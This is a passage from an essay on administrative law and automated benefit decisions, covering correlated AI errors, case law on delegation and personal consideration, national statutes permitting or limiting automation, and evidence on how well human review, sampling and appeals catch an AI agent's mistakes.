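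Creel and Hellman warn that even if agencies buy systems from different companies, those systems may reject the same people because they were trained on similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared hundreds of models and found some evidence for this. In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had especially similar errors. Governments are also encouraging agencies to use the same models. In 2025 the US government's purchasing office arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT for a dollar a year and Gemini for less than 50 cents.

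Courts are poorly suited to dealing with this because judicial review examines one decision by one body. A judge could find that the food aid office had a lawful ground, considered the evidence and gave reasons, and never learn that the same mistake had led another agency to refuse the claimant a heating grant. No agency has broken a duty by using the same software as another. The body that buys the software for all of them could look for the problem by checking whether the agencies refuse the same people, and how many of those people later win on appeal.

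Creel and Hellman's remedy is to use several models that are about equally good and choose one at random for each decision. If one model wrongly rejects Alice and another wrongly rejects Juan, both will get some interviews. This suits jobs and loans, where there are usually many acceptable choices. It might also suit a waiting list for council flats, since cities already use lotteries to choose between equally deserving families. It suits benefits poorly, because everyone who qualifies for a payment is entitled to it. The tenant could fairly object if she lost hers because the city drew the wrong model.

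It would be better to use different models at different stages of a benefits decision. If the tenant appeals and the appeals office uses the model that refused her, it will probably misread the deposit again, and the second refusal will look like confirmation of the first. A different model might make the same mistake, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, but it would at least have a chance of catching it. An official who phones the tenant's sister and asks about the loan would have a better chance.

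## Whether a human official must decide

Private people can delegate most of their decisions. A landlord can let an app choose her tenants, and an investor can let software trade unsupervised. There are some exceptions. For example, trustees of an English charitable trust generally have to choose for themselves who gets the money unless the trust's rules let them delegate. Officials have less freedom, because a statute usually gives a power to a particular person or body, and only that person or body may use it.

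### Delegation, rigid policies and personal consideration

An official can't delegate a power unless the law allows it, though courts apply this rule loosely to central government. In *Carltona* (1943), the English Court of Appeal upheld an order taking over a food company's factory, although a civil servant had made the order for the minister. The court reasoned that ministers can't do everything themselves, and that they answer to Parliament for the officials they choose.

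It's unclear whether software can take the place of the civil servant. A minister could answer to Parliament for choosing a bad agent, much as she does for choosing a bad official. English councils have less freedom to delegate to software, because the statute lets them delegate only to committees, officers and other councils. A council would have to argue that an officer made the decision using the agent as a tool, which is hard to maintain if she never saw the file.

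An official with discretion must also stay open to argument. In *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and the company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords let the ministry keep its policy as long as it would listen to anyone with something new to say. An agency using older software can easily break this rule, because an online form has no box for an unexpected argument. An AI agent can read such an argument, but a city's policy is still rigid if it tells the agent to refuse unexplained deposits without exception.

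Some powers require an official's personal attention. In 1994 Robert Tickner, Australia's minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned work on a bridge to Hindmarsh Island for 25 years to protect an area of Aboriginal significance. The statute required him to consider a report and the attached public submissions, and it didn't let him delegate that task. About 400 submissions arrived the day before he signed the ban. An adviser read them and assured him that the report reflected them adequately.

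In *Tickner v Chapman* (1995), the Federal Court of Australia held that this was not enough and that the public notice was also defective. Chief Justice Black wrote that considering a submission takes an "active intellectual process" directed at that submission. Staff could sort the letters, group identical ones and summarise technical documents, but the minister had to see some letters himself, such as those that relied on photographs. On this reasoning, the minister could have let an AI agent sort the letters, but could not have relied on its assurance that the report covered everything.

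The High Court of Australia has since taken a more relaxed view, holding in *McQueen* (2024) that a minister deciding whether to restore a visa could rely on his department's summary of what the visa holder had written, provided the summary was adequate and accurate. That condition matters more when a language model writes the summary, because one of the models Rickman tested on care records tended to leave out women's problems.

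The duty of personal consideration won't help the tenant much, because it depends on the wording of the statute, and few welfare statutes require a director to read each claim herself.

### When a letter is not a decision

In 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about $1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest that he had asked it to waive. He then received a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43, a figure that supposedly included interest. He relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time. But the official handling his case had only typed some details into a template and had never read the resulting letter. In 2016 the tax office agreed to waive only a very small part of the interest.

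In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three appeal judges thought the letter naturally meant that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process, followed by an act that expresses it. The official had never considered the waiver, partly because he wrongly believed he had no authority to grant it. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought the situation was "unlikely to arise very often".

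Justice Kerr, dissenting, wrote that the usual idea of a decision might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the letter came from the agency's normal work and whether people outside the agency would take it for a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown their letters by pointing to what they had privately thought. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's ruling stands.

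Kerr's test suits AI agents much better than the majority's. The majority was somewhat reassured that a government would usually need evidence that a letter didn't reflect anyone's conclusion. With an agent, that evidence is easy to find because no official reached any conclusion. If the agent refused the tenant, she could argue that the city still had to decide her claim, but if it approved her, the city could demand the money back months later on the ground that it had never decided to pay.

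A private company may find it harder than a government agency to disown what its software tells people. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. In *Pintarich*, the judges asked Pintarich's lawyer whether he wanted to argue that the letter was a contract, or a promise that the tax office couldn't go back on. He did, but they ruled that he had raised the argument too late.

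### Statutes that allow or limit automation

A legislature can remove the doubt by declaring that a computer's decision counts as an official's, though choosing which decisions to include is harder. Kerr noted that Australia made such a declaration in 2011 for registering business names.

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for assessment. A separate, looser rule covers most social benefits and allows full automation unless something about the case calls for an official.

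Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers companies as well as governments. Since May 2018 it has given people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them seriously, as Clyde & Co's *Key Privacy Reforms* (2024) notes. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or explicitly agreed to by the person. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so an office may not escape the restriction by adding a clerk who approves everything. Britain relaxed its version in 2025, replacing most of the restriction with a duty to provide safeguards.

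New Zealand's social security law has allowed automated decisions since July 2023. Donaldson's *Layer 4* reports that an Act passed on May 28, 2026 extended the power to "administrative programmes", meaning help that isn't based on legislation. The tenant's hardship payment might well be one of these. The ministry says it automates only decisions with explicit rules and doesn't use generative AI for them, but Donaldson points out that the ministry chose these limits itself. A later government could drop them without going back to Parliament.

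Australia has gone furthest, a decade after Robodebt began. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a bill to slow spending on the disability scheme, which had 774,456 participants in March. One part would permit automated decisions, and Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making* quotes its wording, which covers decisions involving discretion, evaluative judgment or "a state of mind being formed". The last phrase seems to respond to *Pintarich*. UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, objected that the bill would let a computer determine a person's support needs, and that it required the government to issue guidance without specifying its contents.

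Parliament passed the bill on August 19, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026). The Senate's late changes, listed in the Australian Department of Health's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), did not alter the automation power. But they did require the agency to tell participants why it thinks they owe a debt and give them 28 days to respond, which is an improvement on Robodebt.

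Less than three weeks later, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on automated decision-making. According to OPAX's summary, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), it would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgments, with some exceptions. Agencies would have to assess risks beforehand, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and let a person override high-risk systems. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, would audit them. OPAX records no progress since the bill's introduction, and bills from outside the government rarely pass.

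The government consulted on a general framework until January 2025, and in July 2026 it announced work led by the Attorney-General, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. A narrower duty starts on December 10, 2026. Privacy policies will then have to explain how an organisation uses personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people, even if a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. This duty does not give people a right to a human decision-maker.

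If each of these laws applied to the tenant's city, they would treat her case differently:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Could an agent refuse her with no official involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | In force | No, because the payment is discretionary |
| EU, Article 22 | In force | Only if she explicitly agreed, or if a law allowed it and protected her interests |
| New Zealand, social security powers | In force, widened in May | Probably |
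| Australia, disability scheme | Passed in August | Yes |
| Australia, private member's bill | Before Parliament | Generally no |

### Is there a right to a human decision?

People who want a human to decide usually argue that a person may notice something nobody planned for, can change her mind when she hears a good argument, and can lose her job over a bad refusal. Some also think it's degrading to have your rent money taken away by a machine that can't know what that is like. Pasquale also holds that only a human can give reasons.

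The law professor Aziz Huq doubts that these reasons justify a general right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he examines four possible grounds for one: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, individualised treatment, and harm to others. He argues that people are often less accurate than machines, that human reasoning is also hard to inspect, and that officials also generalise from one claimant to the next. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce and which would cover due process, privacy and discrimination.

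This is persuasive for predictions. If a tool gives each defendant in a group a 20% chance of missing court, anyone can check later whether about a fifth of them did. But nobody can check in the same way whether the money should have gone to the tenant's rent or another applicant's heating, because no later event reveals the right answer. Huq's right therefore offers least in discretionary cases, where the demand for a human is strongest.

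Law professor Cary Coglianese defends automation more strongly. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), he and David Lehr argued that machine learning fits within existing American limits on delegation. They reasoned that officials must give the system a precise, measurable goal, while courts let Congress give agencies far vaguer ones. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), he and Alicia Lai added that human decision-making has its own procedures and flaws, so agencies should compare it with the automated alternative and use whichever does better.

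The comparison is the right test where someone can measure "better". The delegation argument is weaker now, because a city can give an agent built on a language model written instructions such as "help people in genuine hardship", which is about as vague as the vaguest statutes Congress writes.

Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, ask instead why agencies should have so much power at all. The usual American answer is that the world is complicated, and agencies have expertise and can adapt faster than a legislature. An agency that buys a system it doesn't understand gives up both advantages. In the Arkansas home care case, the agency and its partners admitted in court that they often lacked the expertise to find the software's errors. Calo and Citron would still let agencies use the technology, but they want agencies to choose tools that add to their expertise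 and flexibility.

AI agents weaken half of this argument, since they can adapt to unusual cases far better than the Arkansas formula could. But the point about expertise is now stronger, because if the city's agent handles every claim for five years, few people there will still know how to judge one. A right to a human decision will help claimants little if the human has never judged a claim.

### Does human review catch mistakes?

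Many governments promise that a person checks what the software recommends. From 2014, job centres in Poland used a questionnaire and a formula to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks had the final say, but they changed the computer's choice in 0.58% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), by the digital rights group Panoptykon.

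A low figure doesn't prove that the clerks were careless, because the formula might have been right nearly every time. A high figure can be ambiguous too. Donaldson describes a British tool that matches medical evidence to benefit claims. Its early version was right only about a third of the time, and caseworkers corrected the rest. Errors that frequent are easier to catch than those of an agent that errs once in a hundred files.

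Rare errors are easy to miss. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They stopped looking for what they seldom found, and officials reading benefit files probably do the same, although the task is different. As an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of them.

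Evidence from child welfare workers in Allegheny County gives some hope that human review can help. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions about which calls to investigate. Following the county's risk score alone would have produced a 20% gap between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. The workers' actual decisions reduced it to 9%. A smaller gap doesn't show that each decision was more accurate. But these workers had spoken to callers and knew things the score didn't take into account, whereas a reviewer who sees only the agent's file and draft has much less to add.

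Experiments also suggest that blind trust in computers is only part of the problem. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding AI tended to help where people were better at the task, but where the AI was better, adding people tended to make the results worse. Most of these experiments gave people little training or time to learn the AI's weaknesses, so a review team with more of both might do better.

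Reviewers also need the power to change the result. In Australia, an automated tool sets the level of home support for older people from a trained assessor's answers. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found in October that assessors can't change the result even when they think it clinically inappropriate. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional cases in January 2027. Yesil's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) reports that a Senate committee wants legislation to let assessors override the tool.

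One objection to human review is that agencies lack the resources for it. Will records that Rudolf Rojas, the USDA official who called a human in the loop "untenable", said on October 21, 2026, that "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back. He was talking about computer systems and security, not food aid claims, and only about agents with minimal privileges on networks that the agency monitors continuously. At the same event, an official from the border agency supported keeping humans involved.

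Even so, the arithmetic is similar for benefits. If the city's agent refuses 3,000 people a week and a proper check takes 20 minutes, the checks take 1,000 hours, or 25 full-time reviewers. With five reviewers, each file gets four minutes. Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in a 2022 article and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight most of them require. He would make agencies show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. That seems fair, and a city could do it with little effort by mixing in files it knows the agent decided wrongly and counting how many its reviewers catch.

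### Sampling, appeals and reserved cases

The city could check a random sample thoroughly instead of checking every file badly. Suppose 2% of its 3,000 weekly refusals are wrong. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of 150 refusals, or 50 hours in total, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they miss half the errors they look at, the chance is still 78%. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that the agent has a fault, but it doesn't help the other 57 or so people the agent wrongly refused that week unless the city then goes back to look for them.

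Letting people appeal to a person directs staff time to decisions that people dispute, but few people appeal. KFF, a health research group, found that patients and doctors appealed only about 10% of private Medicare plans' refusals of advance approval in 2022, although the plans wholly or partly reversed 83% of the appealed refusals. The people who appealed probably had stronger cases, but it's hard to believe that nearly everyone else had a weak one. An appeal should take one message to start, and it has to reach someone who can pay the claim.

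Governments can also reserve some decisions for people from the outset. Canada does this according to how serious the effects are, and Germany according to whether the decision leaves room for judgment. The Canadian test is easier to apply, since an office can list evictions, deportations and the removal of children in advance. Room for judgment is harder to spot because it can arise in questions that seem to have one right answer. For example, deciding whether a deposit counts as income takes judgment if the deposit is a loan from a relative and the scheme doesn't mention such loans. A developer could build the agent to refer such gaps to an official, much as a law-following agent would refer a doubtful order, but the agent won't recognise all of them.

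A simpler rule is to let the agent approve claims but not refuse them. Since January 2025 California has applied something like this to private health insurers, which need a licensed clinician, not just an algorithm, to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The rule concentrates staff on the cases where a mistake hurts the claimant. It also gives a city that wants to save money a reason to leave doubtful claims in a queue, so it needs a deadline after which the city pays. The agent could then approve the tenant's rent money at midnight, but only an official could refuse it, after reading what she said about her sister's loan. The official would need enough time to ring the sister and the authority to pay.
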